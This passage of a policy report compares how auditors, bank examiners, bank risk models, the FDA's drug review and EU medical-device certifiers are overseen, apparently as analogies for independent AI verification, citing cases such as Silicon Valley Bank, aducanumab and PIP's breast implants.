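The PCAOB is financially independent of auditors, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Logothetis, who became chairman in February 2026, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

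Experience at a large firm is useful for inspecting large firms, but it also makes recusal important, especially in a year when EY's results improved so much. Kramer points out that the chairman's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant also came from EY, and that neither body has said whether they stayed out of decisions about their former employer.

The PCAOB's budget fell by 9% for 2026, and the board has approved $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's agreement (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Enforcement fell much faster. The PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits in 2025 before its previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. Over 98% of that year's fines in such cases came before her departure, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*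 (2026). A change of leadership could cause a temporary gap because cases take a long time to prepare, but this gap is large.

In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it announced plans to close the office that represented investors' interests, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. But in November it created five specialised enforcement units.

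Logothetis also told an advisory group in April that, when choosing what to inspect, inspectors should draw on each firm's own assessment of which clients and parts of the accounts are risky, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This might let the PCAOB inspect more audits. The firms know their clients best, so it could also direct inspectors to real problems. But a firm could use its assessment to steer inspectors away from the audits it least wants examined, unless the PCAOB keeps choosing a good number at random.

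## Bank examiners and banks' own risk models

Unlike auditors, who are hired by the companies they audit, bank examiners work for government agencies. They have a legal right to see everything and can restrict or close a bank. Some work on site at large banks all year, which is why Anthropic compares METR's team to them. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners documented many of its problems but failed to get them fixed before it collapsed in 2023. Large banks also assess some of their own risks, using models that help determine how much capital they need to absorb losses.

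### How examination works

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share the examination of state-chartered banks with state regulators. Federal law lets examiners examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank that gives them a legally privileged document can still withhold it from everyone else, so it has less reason to fear putting things in writing.

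Most small banks get a full examination every 12 or 18 months. According to the Federal Reserve, large banks have dedicated teams of examiners who meet managers, read internal risk reports and compare several banks on the same subject. Senior examiners who leave the regulator must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently oversaw.

Examiners rate each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay people who want their money back) and sensitivity to market risk. The ratings are secret, and a bank may not reveal its own, because news of a bad rating could cause a run. Outsiders therefore rarely learn whether the examiners were right until a bank has failed.

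If examiners find a problem, they can go through increasingly severe steps:

1. They issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention".
2. They negotiate a memorandum of understanding, in which the bank's board commits to specific repairs.
3. Their agency issues a formal order, usually public, that can restrict dividends, growth or risky business. It can also fine the bank and remove its managers.
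4. The authority that granted the charter closes the bank, and the FDIC takes it over.

Banks pay for much of their own supervision. The OCC and most state regulators rely on compulsory fees from the banks they oversee, and the FDIC relies on deposit insurance premiums. The Fed covers its costs from its own income, though it also collects fees from the largest banks. A bank that dislikes its rating cannot withhold its fee, but it can change its charter and pay another agency instead. Countrywide, a big mortgage lender, left the OCC in 2007 for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress voted to abolish that office three years later.

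### Two supervisors for the same bank

Many state-chartered banks have a federal and a state supervisor, who take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation to compare how the two rate the same bank. Because the schedule is fixed, the difference between their ratings cannot come from federal examiners getting the worse banks.

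Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. After federal examinations, banks reported worse loans and lower profits, and held more capital.

Stricter supervisors are not necessarily right, and two of the four economists worked for Federal Reserve Banks when they wrote the first draft. But Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks in states with more lenient supervisors failed more often and repaid less of their government assistance. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rotation because lenient states may differ in other ways.

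In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues attributed part of the state supervisors' leniency to capture by the industry. The published version found no support for explanations based on self-interest, including hopes of a job at a bank. It pointed instead to the weight that state supervisors gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources.

### When the examiners left

In 1983 the federal body that oversaw savings institutions in Texas, Arkansas and three neighbouring states moved its regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision department, 37 refused to move. Most of the 11 who stayed on were low-level administrators, and two field agents had to cover almost 500 institutions, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. Because the rules stayed the same, the move is fairly direct evidence of what examiners add to rules.

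In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that the region's institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent institutions.

Texas's troubled economy in the mid-1980s could explain some of the failures, but *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reported that similar institutions with a different supervisor did not show the same pattern. The extra risk-taking also stopped after the government sent in 250 staff from other regions in 1986 for six weeks of intensive examinations.

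This is strong evidence that having almost no examiners is dangerous, but it does not show how much a tenth examiner helps when there are already nine. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, comes closer to measuring that. It compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size that rank lower because their districts have bigger banks. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

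### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. SVB put much of the deposit money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

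On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

Fed staff who had not supervised SVB then wrote a review in under seven weeks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), they could read internal messages and interview colleagues, and the Fed took the exceptional step of releasing many confidential documents. These are the main events in its account:

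| Date | What examiners found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to mid-2021 | Repeated weaknesses in risk management | Rated management "satisfactory" and liquidity "strong" every year |
| November 2021 | Basic flaws in how SVB prepared for large withdrawals | Issued six findings but put off a downgrade |
| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk programme and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings |
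| August 2022 | Enough evidence, in their view, for a downgrade | Lowered SVB's rating for the first time since at least 2017 and planned a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| March 2023 | A memorandum still in draft | SVB failed before they could deliver it |

SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. Twelve were urgent. But at least 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems and data security, six liquidity, and only one interest-rate risk. Examiners had noticed problems with interest-rate risk in 2020 and 2021, but raised them only as informal advice.

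Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared this style of examination to management consulting. It argued that examiners already had considerable powers and should have used them on the core financial risks. The list of findings partly supports that criticism, though the six liquidity findings, made 16 months before the run, did address a core risk.

### Why nobody enforced the findings in time

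The first reason is that SVB grew faster than its supervision. In 2018 the Fed raised the asset threshold for more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed SVB's move to that supervision by at least three years. Scheduled examination hours at SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. The larger team that took over in 2021 had to learn about the bank from scratch.

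That team quickly saw that SVB was in worse shape than its ratings implied. It considered a downgrade in autumn 2021, but colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory only months before, and everyone involved agreed to collect more evidence first. SVB was also still profitable, which made the weaknesses look less serious.

Staff told the reviewers that since about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No written policy required this. In 2021, staff warned SVB to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

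Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting the later memorandum and never finalized it. The San Francisco Fed, which supervised SVB, had to agree on the text with two groups of staff in Washington and with the California regulator. They also paused to consider whether coming examinations would give them more to include.

Examiners could have acted more forcefully under their existing powers. From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. The review concluded that this broke a liquidity rule and should have led to an urgent finding, but supervisors accepted that the shortfall was "operational". According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, supervisors could also have recommended an enforcement action in May 2022 to limit the bank's risks while it fixed its problems.

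Fed staff in Washington, who grade each regional Reserve Bank's supervision, also missed the problems. They rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision "strong" or "effective" every year from 2019 to 2022, and they had taken part in many of the decisions they were grading.

All this was harder than it looks in hindsight. By autumn 2022 the bonds had already lost much of their value, and an order to raise capital might have started the run earlier. Acting in 2021 would have been more likely to work, because SVB could still have changed its investments at modest cost.

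### Deference inside the New York Fed

The Fed had heard similar criticism before. In 2009 the president of the New York Fed, which supervises several of the largest American banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its staff had missed so much before the financial crisis. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) quotes his confidential report, which described a culture too averse to risk to respond quickly. According to the report, a number of people believed that supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks" and were therefore less forceful in finding problems and following up on them.

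One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim said that senior officials asked him to remove the quotation and that he refused.

The report is based on what employees said, so it cannot be used to estimate how common the problem was, but the employees had little to gain from criticising their employer. Although nobody at the New York Fed depended on a bank for fees, examiners who work with the same managers every day can come to share their views, and they need those managers' cooperation to keep the work pleasant.

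Beim also described slow decisions by consensus. Bankregblog points out in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* that the 2023 review of SVB cites his report. Supervisors evidently still made decisions this way after fourteen years of full access to banks and legal power over them.

### Fewer examiners and narrower priorities

Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, agrees that its supervisors failed at SVB, and her remedy is for them to concentrate on serious financial risks. In October 2025 guidance, the Fed told examiners not to devote "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation", according to Newswav's *Federal Reserve releases new guidance for bank oversight*. Bank trade groups praised the guidance, but her predecessor criticised it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies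 Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) concludes that an April update favours the banks on balance.

Bowman also planned to cut the supervision staff in Washington from nearly 500 posts to about 350 by the end of 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%*, 2025). In October 2026 she announced that the Fed would reorganise supervision into five regions and raise the bank size at which tougher standards begin (Berry, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, 2026).

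The SVB case partly supports her. Examiners spent much effort on matters unrelated to the run, and fewer layers of approval might have produced the memorandum sooner. But weak governance was an early sign of SVB's financial trouble, and examiners who must prove a material financial risk before acting may have to wait until the losses appear. Raising size thresholds would also repeat one of the conditions that kept SVB under lighter supervision.

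Bowman has commissioned another review of the failure from a consulting firm, Starling. She considers the 2023 review too rushed and too internal. That is a fair complaint, but the Fed's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, have since published their own reviews. In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Starling has ties to Randal Quarles, who led the Fed's loosening of the rules in 2019. Bowman voted for the looser rules, so she has chosen who will assess a policy she supported.

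Starling's preliminary findings in September 2026 mainly assessed the conclusions of the three earlier reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). Bowman said supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before SVB collapsed.

Senators have also questioned Fed Vice Chair Bowman about reports that she pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*. If the reports are true, banks have gained some say over who examines them, which making examiners public employees was supposed to prevent.

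### Banks that measure their own risk

In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's model showed that the bank had exceeded its limit on interest-rate risk, so managers changed the model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank. The change brought the modelled risk back within the limit, but the bank's bonds were as risky as before.

More importantly, the largest banks use models to calculate their required capital. Capital is the shareholders' money in a bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks prefer to hold less because they can then make more loans, and more profit, for each dollar shareholders put in.

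In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, agreed on a rule that required banks to hold $8 of capital for every $100 they lent to a company. The requirement was the same for a loan to a solid manufacturer as for a loan to a failing one, so a bank could earn more interest by choosing the riskier borrower without needing more capital.

Basel II, the version agreed in 2004, let large banks estimate the risk themselves. A bank predicts how likely each borrower is to default, and a formula turns the prediction into a capital requirement. Supporters reasonably argued that banks have years of data on their own borrowers, that no regulator could rate millions of loans, and that capital should depend on risk. Supervisors must approve each model before a bank can use it.

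Germany phased in the new approach from 2007. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used this to compare loans under the banks' models with loans still under the older approach, and found that banks systematically reported too little risk. In a 2016 draft, Behn and colleagues put the difference between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

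The financial crisis began soon after the change, so even banks that modeled risk honestly might have underestimated it. But two findings make it unlikely that honest error explains all of the underreporting. Banks underreported more where they had more to gain. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* showed that they also charged higher interest on the loans under their models, even though those loans had lower capital requirements. The banks seem to have known that the loans were risky and priced them accordingly.

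### How a low estimate saves capital

Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion to companies, 1.5% of which will default in a typical year. The table applies the Basel II formula, with its standard assumptions that a bank loses 45% of a defaulted loan and that loans last two and a half years. The last two columns add floors that later rules imposed.

| Default rate the bank reports | Capital under its model | With a 72.5% floor | With a 100% floor |
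|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (accurate) | $845 million | $845 million | $845 million |
| 0.75% | $662 million | $662 million | $800 million |
| 0.25% | $396 million | $580 million | $800 million |

If the bank reports 0.75%, it needs $183 million less capital, so the original $845 million could support almost $12.8 billion of such loans instead of $10 billion. An analyst can reach the lower figure without inventing data, by leaving out a bad year or choosing the more flattering of two defensible methods.

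A supervisor would struggle to prove the estimate wrong. If the bank has 400 borrowers, the accurate rate implies six defaults a year and the low estimate implies three. Three defaults in a year would not be very surprising under either rate, and in a recession the bank can blame a higher number on the economy.

Regulators can check models of trading losses more easily, because they get a new result each day. Under a 1996 rule, a bank predicted a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. If its losses exceeded the prediction on five or more of 250 trading days, its capital requirement generally went up. This gave banks a reason to be accurate, but the method works only when outcomes come quickly and often.

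### The floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much a bank can reduce its required capital by using its own risk models. The bank must also calculate its risk by a standard method, and the total from its models may not fall below 72.5% of the standard total. The committee also set minimum values for some of the banks' estimates and banned the use of their models for certain investments, including most shares. The European Union began to phase in the 72.5% minimum in 2025.

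The United States had already adopted a stricter floor in 2010, shown as 100% in the table. Its largest banks had to meet the full standard requirement even if their models produced a lower one.

The example assumes a standard requirement of $800 million, which makes the 72.5% floor $580 million. That floor doesn't raise the requirement for a bank that reports half the true default rate, but it does for a bank that reports the most extreme estimate. In practice the floor applies to the whole bank, so cautious estimates for mortgages could offset optimistic ones for company loans.

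A higher floor counteracts more underreporting but brings back the fault in the 1988 rule. Once the floor sets a bank's capital requirement, replacing a safe borrower with a risky one in the same category may not raise that requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a short summary of their research, still prefer simpler and more transparent rules. Their evidence is a good reason to accept somewhat crude rules, since a precise formula is of little use when the bank has an interest in the number that goes into it.

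## How regulators review companies' own drug trials

Bank supervisors adopted floors partly because they could rarely prove that a bank's own estimate of its risk was too low. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Like bank supervisors, the FDA relies on evidence from the companies it regulates, but it has better ways to check that evidence. It can influence how a company designs a trial, obtain individual patients' records and redo the analysis.

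### How the work is divided

A drug company pays for the trials of its own drug and runs them, often through contractors. Since 1962, American law has required the company to show that the drug is effective as well as safe. The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two independent trials.

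| Stage | The company | The FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main trials | Proposes the design, the main outcome and the analysis | Comments, and can agree to them in writing |
| During the trials | Recruits doctors and patients and collects the data | Can halt a trial that looks dangerous |
| Application | Submits its reports and the data on each patient | Reanalyses the data, inspects trial sites and factories, and may consult outside advisers |
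| Decision | Can fix problems and reapply after a refusal | Approves or refuses |
| After approval | Reports side effects and runs any further studies the FDA requires | Can demand new warnings or withdraw approval |

A special protocol assessment, a written agreement between a company and the FDA before a trial, stops the company from switching to an outcome measure that makes the drug look better after seeing the results. It also protects the company if FDA staff later change their minds about what counts as proof, though the agency can withdraw from the agreement over a serious scientific or safety problem.

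Patient-level data matter because a summary can hide a choice of analysis that changes the result. Suppose 100 of the 500 patients on a drug stop taking it because of side effects, and 200 of the other 400 improve. The company can report a 50% success rate by counting only the patients who finished, but an FDA statistician with the patient-level data can count all 500 and get 40%, which may be no better than a placebo.

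Inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics that took part in a trial and compare the submitted data with patients' original records. This back-check, much like those in Gujarat, guards against invented results, which some contract laboratories have supplied in safety tests of chemicals. FDA doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists also write separate assessments, which the agency publishes when it approves a drug. In 2025 it began to publish its refusal letters too. Before that, the public usually had only the company's account of why the FDA had refused a drug.

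### Company-funded trials still favour the company

*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as the others, and drew favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often.

The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often than those of other studies did (0.83 times the rate), so part of the problem is how companies describe what they found. Only four papers compared results on side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

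Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments at random, and were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the real drug. A company can do all this properly and still favour its product by comparing it with a weak dose of a rival or recruiting the patients most likely to respond. The favourable results may also have an innocent explanation, since companies tend to pay for large trials only when they expect them to succeed.

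These ratios come from published studies, many of which regulators probably never relied on, so they do not measure how far companies mislead the FDA. FDA reviewers can also object to a weak comparison before the trial begins.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for all trials, because researchers cite successes more than failures.

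### Registering a trial before it starts

In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked at the FDA, and his colleagues compared the agency's files on 12 antidepressants with the results published in journals. FDA reviewers had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals had published all but one of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look successful. A doctor who relied on journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, compared with 51% according to the FDA. The regulator had a much more accurate picture because companies had to submit their unsuccessful trials too.

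Trial registration gives outsiders some of the same protection. Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it and its main outcome before enrolling patients. A 2007 American law made registration compulsory for most later-stage drug trials and required companies to post many of the results. In 2022 Turner's group found that journals had accurately reported about half of the unsuccessful trials of newer antidepressants, compared with roughly one in ten before.

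Committing to an outcome measure in advance may also change how often trials succeed. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials, funded by the US government, of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials. Other things changed too, but the fall is very large, and it suggests that publicly funded researchers had also been choosing outcomes that made treatments look better.

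Registration does little to prevent badly designed trials. A company can register a trial with an unfair comparison years ahead and report the results faithfully, so someone with the power to refuse approval still has to object to the design.

### What the companies' fees pay for

Until 1992 taxpayers funded drug review, and the FDA had too few reviewers. Companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, complained about the delays. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies and hire more staff, and in return the agency promised faster decisions.

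In fiscal year 2025, a full application cost about $4.3 million, and companies paid roughly $400,000 a year for each approved product, according to figures in the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The FDA charges the same application fee whether or not it approves the drug. Only approved products bring in annual fees, but the law sets in advance the total amount to be raised, so an extra approval mainly lowers what other companies pay.

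Industry fees covered 7% of the costs of the FDA's drug review programme in 1993 and 75% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). In 2025 they covered $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, or 77%. At first the fees could pay only for reviewing applications, but Congress later let the FDA spend them on advising companies during development and monitoring safety after approval. The law also sets a minimum for public spending on drug review, but this is only the 1997 amount adjusted for inflation ($288 million in 2025), so it has not stopped the industry's share from growing.

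The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the current median at 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement in treatment. The Chamber also reports that about 70% of new medicines are now approved first in the United States, whereas about 70% used to be approved first abroad. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants the fees renewed, but thousands of extra staff very likely made some difference.

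This is a much better arrangement than the client-pays model, because a company cannot choose its reviewers or withhold its fee if they reject its drug. The industry as a whole has more influence, because the fee law expires every five years and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies before each renewal. Patients' groups can comment, but Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged. In late 2025, the FDA's reserves would have lasted about 11 weeks if the fees had lapsed.

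### Approvals just before the deadline

The FDA's main promise is to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. For most new drugs, this period now starts after a two-month initial check, so the limits are 12 and 8 months from submission, the same as the medians the Chamber reports. A refusal counts as a decision, so a reviewer with doubts can meet the deadline by refusing, but that can delay the company by many months and bring complaints from patients.

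In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems. FDA staff found mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged them but said that the agency's own records also contained errors and that his conclusion still held. In the revised figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few of them could change the result noticeably.

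A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), supported the finding. It showed that deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and the rate fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high for those approved in the last two months before their deadline as for the others. The odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were 3.3 times as high.

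Difficult applications take longer, so drugs approved near the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but could not rule this out. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, found a smaller effect among 222 products approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. Products the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, so a quick review does not seem dangerous in itself. Presumably the easy cases go through fastest.

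Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoid much of this objection by looking at when drugs are approved. Approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and the drugs approved then have more reports of serious side effects and deaths. A drug is unlikely to be more dangerous merely because its review ended in December. The surges also occur without any formal target, so haste is a more likely cause than the industry's money.

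Rushing could be harmful at the end of a review, when staff settle the warnings on the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about rushing labels and having too little time to consult advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee, although the evidence of this was weaker for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline.

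None of this shows that the fee law did more harm than good. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000. There may also be safer ways to save time. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that favours innovation, highlights research on the "breakthrough" label, which gives promising drugs more attention from senior FDA staff. The research found that the label shortened the last stage of development by about a quarter with no visible loss of safety.

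### Aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, although the agency's outside advisers had voted heavily against it. Biogen had run two large, almost identical trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. After more data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial seemed to have declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, while the other trial showed no benefit.

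Biogen argued that too few patients in the failed trial had received the full dose for long enough. This was possible, but once people have seen a result they can usually find a reason for it, which is why trials fix their analysis in advance. The FDA's clinical reviewers found the successful trial persuasive, but its statistical reviewer did not. In November 2020 the agency asked its advisers whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven who voted said no, and one was uncertain.

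The FDA then used a different route, accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a biological measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. But officials had told the advisers that the FDA was not relying on amyloid, so the committee never voted on the argument the FDA used to approve the drug. Three committee members resigned. Scans showed brain swelling in about 35% of patients on the high dose, mostly without symptoms. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

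Two House committees reported in December 2022 that the process had been "rife with irregularities". FDA staff and Biogen had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email discussions in a year, and they had written a joint briefing document for the advisers. The FDA answered that it had based its decision on the science and that its job requires frequent contact with companies.

The FDA also uses that contact to get companies to run better trials, so banning it would be a mistake. But staff who have spent a year helping a company interpret its data are poorly placed to judge the result. This problem looks more like the deference that David Beim described at the New York Fed than an effect of user fees.

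Other organisations limited the damage. The European regulator's experts recommended refusal, and Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, covered the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned it in 2024. Critics had drawn much of their evidence from the FDA's published reviews, which included its statistician's objections. The FDA reviewers' faith in amyloid now looks less strange, because a similar drug, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial, but those results came out more than a year after the approval.

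### Staffing and review policy up to 2026

In April 2025 the US health department began to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, and said it would spare drug reviewers. Total staff time on drug review rose by 3% in fiscal year 2025, to the equivalent of 5,153 full-time employees, but that figure includes paid leave, and the cuts began halfway through the year. The inspections office spent 18% less staff time on drug review than the year before. The main drug centre filled only one of four extra reviewer posts.

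FDA met all ten of its review-time goals for applications received in fiscal year 2024 and was meeting eight of the ten for 2025, according to its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. It approved 76% of the 2024 priority applications and 68% of the standard applications in the first round of review.

The FDA's leaders want to go faster. In June 2025 they introduced vouchers that promise a decision within one or two months on drugs they consider a national priority. The studies of deadlines are a reason to watch those drugs closely. In February 2026 they announced that one well-controlled trial, with supporting evidence, would normally be enough for approval. The FDA had already accepted single trials for many cancers and rare diseases, and one large trial can be more convincing than two poor ones. But a second trial also protects against a result that came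 from chance or from how the sponsor designed the first, so reviewers will have to examine the supporting evidence much more carefully.

The current fee law expires on 30 September 2027. In August 2026 the FDA published the deal it proposes for the following five years. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes it as the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before, with less hiring. The deal would also pay for an independent assessment of first-round reviews and of how FDA staff communicate with companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the assessment because it thinks the agency too often refuses drugs that it later approves, frequently over problems at factories. Needless refusals harm patients, but an assessment aimed at delays would not reveal whether the FDA approves some drugs too easily, and the companies that negotiated the deal have less reason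 to want that checked.

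## Private certifiers of medical devices

The European Union leaves the approval of medical devices to certifiers that the manufacturer chooses and pays. In contrast, the FDA has its own staff review new drugs, and a drug's maker cannot choose its reviewers. Most of the EU certifiers are private companies. EU law calls them notified bodies because member states designate them and then notify the European Commission. The system combines the client-pays model with accreditation, as proposals for licensed AI verifiers would.

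### How a device gets its certificate

EU law sorts medical devices into classes by risk. Manufacturers can themselves assess most of the simplest devices, such as ordinary bandages. A notified body must assess riskier devices, up to Class III, which includes pacemakers and breast implants. *Conformity Assessment of Medical Devices* (Stange and Julian, 2026) gives an insider's account of the process, as Stange is an executive at TÜV SÜD, a large German notified body.

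1. The manufacturer applies, and the notified body checks that the file is complete and that it has the right staff for the job.
2. Specialists read the technical documents, including the clinical evidence.
3. Auditors visit the factory to examine its quality system, meaning the procedures that should make every device match the approved design.
4. The notified body tests samples from the factory or the market.
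5. The manufacturer corrects any faults, and the notified body decides whether to issue a certificate, which lasts up to five years.

The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it in every member state. A company in Portugal can hire a notified body in Slovakia and sell its device to German hospitals without approval from German regulators, though they can act against the device later if it proves dangerous.

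Some current rules limit shopping for a lenient certifier. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same device, and it must disclose earlier refusals. Notified bodies also may not advise manufacturers on how to gather evidence, whereas FDA staff routinely give drug companies such advice.

National authorities, with experts from other EU countries, vet each notified body before designating it and inspect it every year afterwards. They must also review some of its assessments, a limited form of back-check. In July 2026 the European Commission released member states' summaries of the previous year's monitoring (*Monitoring notified bodies new MDR and IVDR reports*, 2026).

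### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French implant manufacturer, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland in 1997. PIP's approved design used medical-grade silicone gel, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had told staff to hide this from TÜV.

TÜV examined the design documents and audited the quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 it made eight visits to PIP, all announced in advance, but never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. It therefore checked a procedure for making safe implants, but PIP did not follow that procedure after the auditors left.

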